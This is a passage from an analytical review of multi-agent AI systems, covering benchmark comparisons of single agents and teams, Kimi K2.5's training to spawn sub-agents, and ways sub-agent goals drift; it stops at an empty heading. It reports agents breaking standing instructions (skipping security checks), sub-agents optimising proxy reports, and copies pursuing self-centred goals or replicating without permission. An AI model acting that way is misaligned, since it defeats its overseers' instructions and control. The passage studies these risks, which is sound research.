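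Trammell does not estimate how fast parallelisation technology improves, and says that hardly anyone has studied the question. His analysis is therefore a reason to doubt precise forecasts of explosive growth, not evidence that it won't happen. In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, or runaway growth, within six years. They say that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. According to Trammell, however, models of technological development had not included parallelisation technology.

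He identifies two obstacles in AI research. First, experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones, as in Amdahl's law. More computing power allows more experiments at once, but shortening each one requires an advance such as faster chips. Second, it is impossible to run every possible experiment at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be $2^{10\text{ trillion}}$ possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the structure needed to store them.

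The other obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results and divide themselves sensibly among promising ideas. They have some advantages over people, because new instances can start with the same weights and context and can exchange code and records without years of training. Trammell expects coordination to improve greatly when AI researchers replace human ones, but perhaps only once.

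Identical instances also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. A system therefore has a reason to make its researchers differ, even though identical ones would be easier to coordinate. Trammell expects that further training will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

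Trammell proposes an experiment to find how many agents can usefully work on one problem. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model faster to train, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. The results would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and how much larger a group could usefully be with better coordination tools.

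Such a limit would apply to each problem separately. A system that could use only 1,000 agents to improve one algorithm might use another 1,000 on an unrelated problem in medicine, with few links between the two groups. A domain with many unrelated problems could therefore keep far more agents busy than any one of them.

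## Experiments with one agent and with several

Researchers have already run smaller versions of the experiment that Trammell proposes. They give the same tasks to one language-model agent and to a team of agents, and compare the results. A team may do better just because it usually reads and writes far more text than a single agent.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent that used that many tokens on a question might also give a better answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), who cite Anthropic's system in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, therefore set out to give every arrangement the same prompts, tools and computing budget, and to vary only the model and the way the agents worked together.

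### Five arrangements and six kinds of task

They compared five arrangements:

- One agent does everything in a single sequence of steps.
- Three independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Three agents in a decentralised team debate for three rounds, and each can send messages to all the others.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives work to three sub-agents and combines what they find, for up to five rounds.
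- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its sub-agents can also exchange some messages directly.

The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five arrangements on four benchmarks. They ran only eight on the other two benchmarks because one model was no longer available. That makes 260 configurations in total. The table gives the average share of tasks solved by one agent and by the centralised team.

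| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator and sub-agents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 | +80.8% |
| Web research | 0.318 | 0.319 | +0.2% |
| Office work | 0.629 | 0.621 | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 0.522 | 0.506 | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 0.344 | 0.278 | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.282 | −50.3% |

All four kinds of team did much better than one agent at financial analysis, with gains of 57 to 81%. All four did much worse at planning, with losses of 39% for the hybrid team and 70% for the independent agents. The decentralised team did best at web research and office work, gaining 9.2% and 5.6%. Averaged over every benchmark and type of team, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, because the large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

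Records of the agents' work suggest why the two extremes differ. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into the crafting grid and makes the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single look-up, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations, without any of them having to wait for the others.

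These results fit Simon's account of nearly decomposable problems. Kim and colleagues also score the complexity of each benchmark. They give financial analysis and planning almost the same score (0.407 and 0.419), and conclude from this that what matters is whether the parts of a task depend on each other in sequence. The conclusion is plausible, but the scores are poor evidence for it because they partly reflect how badly teams had done on each benchmark.

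### Overhead and errors

Teams took many more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than a single agent. In the next table, overhead is the percentage of additional turns relative to a single agent.

| Arrangement | Turns | Overhead | Trace-level error amplification | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.466 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 0.370 |
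| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 0.477 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 0.463 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 0.452 |

With the average budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt, one agent would have about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team about 110. Kim and colleagues think this explains much of the damage to planning. Keeping track of a long chain of dependent steps uses most of an agent's budget, and messages then take up the tokens it needs for reasoning.

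The budgets may not have been equal. The single agent could take at most ten steps, whereas the three sub-agents in a centralised team could take 45 between them. The paper also reports that one agent achieved five times as many successes per thousand tokens as a hybrid team, although the two solved nearly the same share of tasks, so the team seems to have used more tokens. If the teams did use more computation, their gain on financial analysis is less impressive and their losses on planning are worse than they look.

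The column on error amplification is easy to misread. One agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so no team could have failed 17 times as often. The measure that compares failures directly is task-level amplification,

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{team's failure rate}}{\text{single agent's failure rate}}.$$

On planning, one agent failed 43.2% of the tasks and the independent agents failed 83%, so the amplification (the ratio of the two failure rates) is about 1.9. On financial analysis, the centralised team failed less often than one agent, so its amplification is about 0.57. Kim and colleagues give a typical range of 1.1 to 1.3.

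Trace-level amplification estimates the extra work caused by agents' failures to coordinate, using the tokens in the records of each run. It was lowest for the centralised team, where the orchestrator can catch a sub-agent's mistake before it reaches the answer. The independent agents had neither this check nor a vote like the one in Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle, so their poor result is better evidence about joining answers without comparing them than about working separately. After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, trace-level amplification had no clear effect on the share of tasks solved.

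### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The explanation is that a good agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordinating a team stays the same. If this holds generally, a system that became more capable would have less reason to split for any given kind of task, and would keep its teams for tasks that were still hard for it.

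The figure comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 configurations. On software repair and command-line work, the rule was correct for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. It has exceptions in both directions. A decentralised team did slightly better on the office tasks even though a single agent solved 62.9% of them. On command-line work, a single agent solved only 34.4% of the tasks, yet adding an orchestrator worsened performance.

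The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline claim suggests. One term in the equation makes additional agents less useful when a single agent is already good. Its p-value, the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, is 0.004 if each configuration counts as separate evidence. But the configurations come from only six benchmarks, and when the researchers allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. A different term stayed below that limit. It shows that teams tend to do well on the tasks that one agent does well on, which Kim and colleagues count as confirmation of the threshold, but it doesn't show whether adding agents helps.

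Three newer models tested on web research fit the general pattern. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the tasks alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The model with the highest score alone gained least, which is consistent with the threshold, but three models on one benchmark are too few to show where the threshold lies.

The full equation explains about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). A simpler one, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that the researchers held back, but these came from the same benchmarks. It also predicted that a hybrid team would do best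 for each of the three newer models, and was wrong each time.

The tests of software repair and command-line work used only 20 tasks each, so the result for any one configuration is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Developers have also replaced nearly all of these models with better ones. The large differences between financial analysis and planning would probably remain in larger tests with newer models, but the figure of 45 might not.

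A smaller test, relevant to how a large system might organise itself, varied the number of agents from one to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. The seven-agent result seems to conflict with the paper's claim that fixed budgets leave each agent too little to work with when there are more than three or four.

The second experiment mixed a strong and a weak model in the same centralised team. A GPT-5 orchestrator with weak sub-agents solved 19% of the web tasks, while a weak orchestrator with GPT-5 sub-agents solved 21%. The corresponding figures were 37% and 42% for Claude models, and 18% and 23% for Gemini. The differences are small for 100 tasks, but the teams with strong sub-agents did better in all three cases, which suggests that a strong orchestrator can't make up for weak sub-agents.

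### Training a model to divide its work

In these experiments the researchers decided how many agents there would be. A better test of the claim that a system would split itself is to let the system decide. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, came closest to this when it trained Kimi K2.5 to create its own sub-agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report, calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

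1. The developers use saved versions of the model as sub-agents and freeze them, so that training never changes their weights. Only the orchestrator learns.
2. They give the orchestrator tasks such as searching many sources, reading long documents or downloading large sets of files. The instructions don't tell it to divide the work, but one agent working in sequence would struggle to finish within the limits on steps and tool use.
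3. At each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or creates a group of sub-agents, which work at the same time and report back.
4. A reward scores the whole attempt.

Freezing the sub-agents avoids having to decide which of them to correct. That would be hard, because whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which sub-agents did their jobs. The orchestrator treats their reports like web search results. The developers began with small sub-agents to save computation and later moved to larger ones.

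The reward for an attempt has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The term $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the answer, and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. The developers added $r_{\text{parallel}}$ to counter what they call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything as a single agent even though it could use others. But an orchestrator rewarded for creating sub-agents may create them for no purpose, and the number of sub-agents did rise without any sensible division of the task. The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ counters this by rewarding subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much $r_{\text{parallel}}$ and $r_{\text{finish}}$ count.

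The developers also changed how they measured time. If $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps that the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ the number that its $i$th sub-agent takes, then

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big).$$

Only the slowest sub-agent in each stage therefore adds to the critical-step count. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 20, 30 and 50 steps. Together the sub-agents take 100 steps, but the stage has only 51 critical steps. Dividing the 20-step job would not change that count, while dividing the 50-step job into two equal halves would reduce it to 31. A limit on critical steps thus encourages the orchestrator to break up its longest jobs, but not to reduce total computation.

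The trained system scored higher with its swarm of sub-agents than alone on all three benchmarks in the report:

| Benchmark | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, hard questions that need web research | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, collecting many facts from the web | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| The developers' own tests of large, divisible jobs | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached the easiest target score in a third of the time, and this fraction fell to less than a quarter as the target got harder.

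A single agent can get most of the swarm's accuracy gain on BrowseComp without any sub-agents, by clearing its context. A long search fills up the context, and an agent that clears out the accumulated material can keep working. One agent that did this scored 74.9, which is 14.3 points above the plain single agent and 3.5 below the swarm. *Kimi K2.5* presents the swarm as a better way to manage context, since each sub-agent keeps its own working notes and passes on only what matters. That is a real advantage, and the swarm also needed fewer critical steps.

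### Whether the model had its own reason to split

The developers withdrew the reward for creating sub-agents by reducing both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training. By the end, the orchestrator benefited from a sub-agent only if it improved the result or saved time. The average number of sub-agents working at once still rose during training. This is evidence that, once the model had learned how to divide work, doing so was worthwhile on these tasks even without the extra reward.

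Training still pushed the orchestrator to split its work after the reward was gone. The limit on critical steps stayed in place, and the developers had chosen tasks that a single agent could hardly finish in sequence. Kimi's announcement of the model describes a bottleneck that "makes sequential execution impractical", which the developers introduced to force parallel strategies to emerge. An orchestrator trained under these conditions would learn to divide its work even if it wouldn't do so under milder ones.

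Serial collapse, the orchestrator's tendency to work alone, counts against the idea that splitting comes naturally, but it isn't decisive. *Kimi K2.5* calls it a local optimum, meaning a strategy that no small change improves although a very different one would be better. An orchestrator that is bad at delegating gets poor results when it tries, so it stops trying and never improves. A far more capable system might see the advantage of delegating without having to discover it by chance during training, or it might see that working alone was good enough.

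One could distinguish these possibilities by training the orchestrator to delegate, then removing both the time limit and the reward for delegating, and continuing to train it on a mixture of tasks, some easy to divide and some not. The incentive would come from the tasks if the orchestrator kept creating sub-agents where they helped, and from the time limit if it gradually went back to working alone.

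The training does show that a system has an incentive to use temporary sub-agents when it needs an answer soon and its task has many separate parts, because they then do better than one agent working in sequence. Real systems are often short of time, so this situation is realistic. But the time saved on a wide search comes mainly from doing many searches at once, and a single agent could send out 20 searches together and read the results itself. The fairest comparison would be between a swarm and one agent with parallel tools and a well-managed context. Sub-agents have an advantage over such an agent only when the searches need judgement along the way, such as deciding which link to follow next.

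Moonshot has since enlarged the swarm. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how developers train teams of agents, reports that Kimi K2.6 can run up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, up from 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. These are the company's own figures, and Zhang stresses that nobody has reproduced them independently. They describe what the system can handle and don't show that 300 sub-agents do better than 100 on any task.

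Zhang also looked at which of an orchestrator's decisions developers train directly, and found that none of the 84 works surveyed gave a reinforcement-learning method for deciding when to stop. That gap would matter for a system choosing its own size, because a team keeps using resources for as long as it runs.

### How well models direct a team

The gain from dividing a task depends on the orchestrator's skill. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill on 400 problems of eight kinds, including diagnosing faults in computer systems, hunting for treasure on an unknown map and writing long surveys. The orchestrator had to divide each problem, choose a model and a role for each sub-agent, and combine the results. It could see only part of the material, and it couldn't use tools or answer by itself.

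GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, with an average score of 50.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 43.5. The small models that served as sub-agents scored between 18 and 24 when they worked alone. Much of this difference may reflect the orchestrators' greater ability, so it is more useful to compare Claude Haiku 4.5's scores in the two roles, since it was the only model tested in both. It averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone. As an orchestrator, it scored higher on mathematics (44.0, against 31.6 alone) but lower on downloading batches of files (34.3, against 40.1 alone).

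As orchestrator, Haiku could also call on other models, and the study doesn't control for the amount of computation used, so part of Haiku's gain may have come from something other than dividing the work. The rules required every orchestrator to delegate, so the test can't show whether any of them would have chosen to.

Gao and colleagues had a language model grade each stage of the orchestrators' work. Combining results consistently got lower grades than dividing and delegating tasks, and the weaker models had the most trouble with it. Giving the agents a shared goal would not remove this difficulty.

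Running more sub-agents at once didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Kimi's average score was 32.8, slightly below Haiku's. A model that has learned to divide its work readily may therefore divide it more than is useful, at least outside its training setting. Spending more didn't reliably help either, and some cheap teams did almost as well as the expensive ones on several tasks.

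Performance improved on several representative tasks when the researchers added lessons from earlier runs to the orchestrator's context. Some of the coordination overhead therefore comes from inexperience, and a system could reduce it by keeping good records.

### How many agents a job can use

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the size of a team from one agent to 32. The title refers to an observation in software engineering that adding people to a project can slow it down. The agents built web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, using the same instructions and model each time.

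As the team grew, the number of tokens per agent fell, reached its lowest point at around eight agents for nearly every application, and then rose. Wu and colleagues call teams of about eight agents efficient. But the job was the same whatever the size of the team, and the total number of tokens kept rising as agents were added. One agent would therefore have been the best choice for building an online shop with as few tokens as possible.

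An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a job takes 64 units of fixed work, plus 10 for each agent, plus a cost of communication equal to the square of the number of agents. In total it costs

$$64 + 10n + n^2.$$

One agent uses 75 units. Eight agents use 208 in total, or 26 each, and 32 agents use 1,408, or 44 each. Use per agent is lowest with eight because they share the fixed work and communication still takes few units. However, eight agents together use almost three times as many units as one agent would for the same job.

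The study supports the idea that coordination costs eventually grow faster than the team, but it doesn't show that eight agents is a good number. That would depend on how much faster or better the larger team worked, and this part of the study measured only tokens. Wu and colleagues also propose a more structured team in which a coordinator handles most of the communication. This team used about as many tokens as other systems and produced work of similar quality, but took longer.

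### Teams that organise themselves

Some developers already use far larger groups. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, mention a case in which tens of thousands of agents worked on a proof connected with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Their own experiment is much smaller and has no orchestrator. Each team consists of several copies of one model, with no assigned roles. Each copy decides how long to work alone, when to send a message and whether to read those it receives.

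All the copies get the same reward. If the team fails, it gets nothing. If at least one member finds the answer, the reward is

$$R = 1 - 0.25\,u,$$

where $u$ is the share of its token allowance that the team has used. A team that succeeds with half its allowance gets 0.875. Messages cost tokens, so the copies learn to send them only when they help.

In the first task, every agent receives a different private number, and one agent has to list all of them in order. No agent can do this alone, and the task gets harder as the team grows. Suppose each number reaches an agent correctly 90% of the time. With four agents, it gets all three of the others' numbers 73% of the time, but with 16 agents, it gets all 15 only 21% of the time. To keep the chance at 73%, each number would have to arrive correctly about 98% of the time.

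In the second task, the agents search a branching set of rooms for an exit. Any of them could succeed alone, so running more of them helps even if they don't communicate. If each has a 20% chance, at least one of four succeeds 59% of the time, and at least one of 16 succeeds 97% of the time. Communication is worthwhile only if it improves on these rates, for example by letting agents tell each other which branches are empty.

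Jha and colleagues trained teams of four and tested larger ones. With eight agents, the teams solved more than 25 times as many of the number problems as the best alternative. In the search task, communication cut repeated work by nearly half, and the teams beat the same number of separate agents by up to 9.4 percentage points. The separate agents had the same training and test budgets as the teams, so this is better evidence that cooperation helps than most comparisons provide.

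The models were very small, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and both tasks were toy problems. The large gain came in a task that no agent could do without sharing information. The gain was modest where one agent could do the task alone, as team theory would predict.

Cooperation also required the shared reward, and it broke down when each agent's reward depended on its own success instead. Sending a message then disadvantaged the sender and benefited a teammate. This supports Wei Dai's view that a common goal removes much of the cost of coordination, with evidence from copies of a single model rather than from people in companies. The agents that failed to cooperate were also copies, so being identical isn't enough to make copies cooperate.

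The researchers in this experiment decided that the copies would work as a team, fixed how many there were, and gave each one private information. The agents learned only how to work together. A system that started with all the information would have had no reason to divide it among separate copies.

### Sub-agents that last for one task

Almost all the sub-agents in these experiments were temporary. They received a piece of a task, worked on it and returned a result. If Kimi K2.6 used all 300 of its sub-agents and all 4,000 of its steps, each sub-agent would have about 13 steps on average. The only data a sub-agent has to itself is its context, which it normally loses when the job ends. Even in the teams without an orchestrator, agents kept their private information only until the problem was over. Where there was an orchestrator, it set the sub-agents' objectives and chose what to do with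 their answers.

These are weak examples of sub-agents by the tests of decision, data, objective and control. They have some autonomy, but they exist only as long as they are useful to the centre. In terms of the earlier formula, the experiments measure the gain from division minus the overhead of coordination, $G - C$. The expected loss from drift, $D$, is close to zero because the sub-agents have so little time to change. Kimi's sub-agents could not change even during training, because the developers had frozen them.

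Researchers could test whether a system would choose to keep sub-agents long-term by giving an orchestrator a long series of related jobs. After each job, the orchestrator would decide whether to close a sub-agent or keep it along with its records. Keeping it would use storage and require time to read old notes. The orchestrator should also be able to take over the records and close the sub-agent, since that would preserve what the sub-agent had learned without keeping a second decision-maker.

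If the orchestrator still chose to keep its sub-agents, that would be much better evidence for lasting division than any swarm that dissolves once it has an answer. The experiment would also have to run long enough for the sub-agents to accumulate experience that the orchestrator had never seen. That experience would be the reason to keep them, and it could also change their goals.

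## How the goals of sub-agents come to differ

Goal drift can affect an undivided system as well as one with lasting sub-agents. A single agent can depart from its instructions as its history grows (drift within one run), which is a different problem from the parts of one system coming to pursue different things (drift between parts). If a system would have drifted anyway, only the additional drift is a disadvantage of splitting.

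There are at least five ways in which the parts' goals can come apart.

### A subgoal replaces the goal

A system that builds houses might create a sub-agent to build the stairs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, warns against a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. Such a sub-agent might take space from the bedrooms or spend the roof budget on marble steps. Demski and Garrabrant argue that subgoals should "point back" to the main goal, so that the sub-agent cares about stairs only as part of a house.

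Suppose a system that builds houses gives the stairs to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent took everything about the house into account, it would duplicate the whole system's work, and the system would gain nothing by dividing the job. The sub-agent's objective therefore has to leave something out. The system can use prices to make up for some of what is missing. For example, it could charge the sub-agent for floor space, but the sub-agent might still block a fire exit if the system had not put a price on that.

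The central system often rewards a sub-agent for a report or a score, which the sub-agent can improve without improving the work itself. Demski and Garrabrant connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once somebody optimises for it.

They think it might not be very difficult to align subgoals that an AI sets deliberately, provided that it knows how to delegate its goals. That helps the case for splitting. Alignment is harder when the system cannot specify a part and has to find it by trial and error, as training does. Such a part may have its own objective, which only needs to have been useful in the cases the system tested. In their example, a system that wants pizza finds a part that enjoys kneading dough. This part would do well as long as the system wanted pizza, but it might keep kneading when the system didn't want any.

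Current teams of agents have a mild form of the problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that repeatedly rejected answers that were already good enough, which sent the other agents back to work and could turn a success into a failure. A supervisor trained to step in at such moments raised the score of a team with five roles by 5.34 points, while an untrained supervisor lowered it. The verifier's goal was too narrow from the start and did not change during the task.

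### Instructions lose content

A computer can copy an instruction exactly, so nothing disappears until an agent rewrites it. But delegation usually involves rewriting, because each sub-agent needs instructions for its own part of the job. As an illustration, suppose that each rewriting keeps 99% of the content that matters. After ten steps,

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90,$$

so about 90% remains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula with 97% per step, and gets a loss of 14.1% after five steps and 26.3% after ten. Both rates are assumptions.

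If every agent directs ten others, the tenth level below the centre has ten billion agents, so a system could become enormous before its instructions lost much on the way down. A sub-agent that runs for a long time is a greater risk. If it rewrote its notes every day from the previous day's version and kept 99% of the content each time, less than 3% of the original would remain after a year.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much content models lose from documents, though not from instructions. It gave 19 models files from 52 professional fields, including accounting and music notation. Each model made an edit and then reversed it, ten times, so perfect work would have restored the original. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss for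 all 19 models was about half. Gemini did best, keeping 80.9%, or about 98.9% per edit.

The 99% in the illustration is therefore reasonable for a good model from early 2026, at least for this kind of work. But the models tended to make a few severe errors rather than many small ones, so one sub-agent might receive its instructions intact while another's lacked something vital. The type of document also mattered a lot, and 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code without loss.

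Restrictions seem especially likely to weaken or get lost when one agent passes them to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests this with an instruction to stop. A summary can reduce the instruction to a caveat, and a deadline placed before it can make it look like a small change to work already under way. A separate model audited the handoffs and found losses in 28.3% of the 120 cases that put a deadline first, and in none of the 120 that passed the restriction on directly.

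Some information never gets into the instructions. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), an agent leaves out observations that it doesn't yet know are important. If it takes several agents' experience to work out a rule, each may leave out a clue that the next one needs. People, at least, can avoid this loss. The same paper cites research from 2021 in which people in chains each played two lives of a video game and left a message for the next player. The chains did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives.

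Reports to the centre lose content too. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), GPT-5 scored 89% on a task about GDP when it worked alone, but 35% when it had to delegate. The score rose to 44% when the sub-agents had to report any web pages they could not open. With reports this incomplete, the centre might not notice that a sub-agent had misunderstood its task.

Losing an instruction is less serious than acquiring a new goal, because a sub-agent that has only lost a restriction would presumably accept it again when reminded, although somebody has to know that it needs reminding.

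### Parts learn from different data

Sub-agents with different data can disagree even if their goals haven't drifted. Suppose two copies of a purchasing system both drop any supplier that is late more than 20% of the time. One copy records 2 late deliveries out of 20 from a supplier and keeps it, while the other records 8 out of 20 from the same supplier and drops it. If they pool their records, they find 10 late deliveries out of 40, or 25%, and both drop the supplier.

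Parts that see different data can develop different goals if they also learn what to aim for from those data. Suppose both copies learn what counts as good service from their customers, who reward low prices in one city and speed in the other. After a year the copies might agree on every fact about a supplier and still disagree on whether to use it. Pooling their facts would not settle this disagreement, so the centre can use pooling as a rough test of whether copies differ in goals or in beliefs.

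In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects differences in goals to arise from ordinary use, as people, companies and armies each adapt a general model to their own needs. A single optimiser would have less reason to let its parts learn different values, but it might do so by accident if it let them learn from local feedback.

Two copies of a model with identical weights and instructions can behave in opposite ways because they work on different code. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues tested coding agents in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026). They gave each agent twelve programming requests and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one version, the agent had to export user records without making them anonymous. Half of the tests included comments in the code that argued against the instruction. GPT-5 mini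 followed the instruction when these comments were absent and broke it almost every time when they were present.

However, breaking the instruction was not always disloyal. The strongest comments claimed to be legal notices banning the practice immediately, and a developer might well want an agent to obey those. The comments also changed only the model's context, so a fresh copy without them would have started again from the original instruction. A sub-agent that had retrained its weights on local data would not return to its old goal so easily.

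### Goals refer to "me" or "here"

Even a perfect copy can be a competitor if its goal is indexical, like the goal of being the one who helps the user. Suppose a system at site A has the goal of keeping "this site" supplied with power, and it sends a copy of itself to site B. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the amounts of power that the two sites receive, the copies now maximise

$$U_A = x_A \qquad \text{and} \qquad U_B = x_B.$$

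There are 10 units to share, and each copy's goal is best met if its own site gets all 10. If the goal had been to keep all the sites supplied, both copies would have maximised $x_A + x_B$ and had no reason to compete for the power.

This conflict begins as soon as the copy arrives, before it has learned anything new. More accurate copying can't prevent it, because the goal is already worded identically in both. Genetically identical animals can compete for food for a similar reason.

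Training can easily give a sub-agent an indexical goal, meaning one that refers to the agent itself, such as raising "my score". This can happen even if the designers only wanted the team to do well. In the experiment by Jha and colleagues, copies of a small model stopped cooperating when each copy's reward depended on its own success.

Copies with indexical goals might still cooperate. Suppose each copy can share the power or grab it, with these payoffs:

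| | B shares | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A grabs | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Whatever B does, A gets more by grabbing, and the same is true for B. But if the two run the same code and have had the same experiences, they will make the same choice, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent in this position should reason as though it controlled both copies, and note that decision theorists disagree about such cases. The argument for cooperating also gets weaker over time. After ten years on Mars, a copy could no longer be sure that its twin on Earth would reach the same conclusion.

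### Some parts multiply faster

The goals in a population can change even if no part ever changes its own goal. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will affect AI agents if they meet three conditions, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Variation: the agents differ in their traits, such as their goals or their ability to plan.
2. Retention: each new version resembles earlier ones.
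3. Differential fitness: some variants propagate faster than others.

In Hendrycks's hypothetical example, some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, and others tell them only not to get caught. Agents with the weaker rule have more options and tend to perform better, so their designs spread even if the agents don't intend it.

Suppose that one part out of 1,000 makes 10% more copies of itself in each round than the others do. After 73 rounds, its descendants will outnumber all the others combined, whatever goals they pursue. If a round lasts a day, this takes less than eleven weeks.

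Hendrycks supports the argument with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes in a population. If $z$ is the trait, $w$ is the number of copies that each part leaves, and every copy is exact, the change in one round is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The covariance measures whether parts with more of the trait leave more copies. If the centre gives every part the same number of copies, the covariance is zero and selection changes nothing.

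Hendrycks writes about competing companies and armies, and he accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the struggle between them. A single optimiser that controls all copying inside its domain already has that coordination. It could still create some selection by giving more computing power to the parts that report the best results, since this rewards parts that only look useful as well as those that are useful. Selection would be much harder to stop if parts could acquire resources or make copies without permission.

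### Experiments on drift within one run

Most experiments on goal drift follow one agent through a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave them the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund invested in. The two goals required different stocks. The researchers then added pressure towards the other goal, such as emails from unhappy investors, but never directly told the models to switch goals.

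They measured drift by the share of the available money that the agent put into the right stocks. If $\phi_b$ is that share without pressure and $\phi_e$ is the share in the test, the score is

$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e,$$

or zero if the agent did no worse than before. An agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal, removed most of the drift. Much of the drift may therefore have come from uncertainty about what the fund's owners wanted.

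Another test more closely resembles the stair-builder's problem. The agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, then return to its main goal. Agents drifted more after longer profit-seeking phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps. Agents were worse at selling the stocks they already owned than at buying the right new ones, so an agent whose goal changes may leave its old commitments in place.

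To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. The agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of their earlier actions, but the evidence for this is only suggestive, as most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

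The models have since improved. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. Models still drift in some other settings. In the coding experiment by Saebo and colleagues, the agent had an instruction to skip a security check to save time, but the code contained comments in favour of the check. An independent model that looked for deliberate violations found that GPT-5 mini made none at first, but violated the instruction in every run by the ninth step.

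A single system could also drift in all these ways, so these results don't show that splitting makes drift worse. Splitting might even reduce drift if each job goes to a new sub-agent with a short history. The results are a stronger argument against long-lived sub-agents, because each one accumulates its own history and some may drift while others don't.

### Experiments on inherited drift

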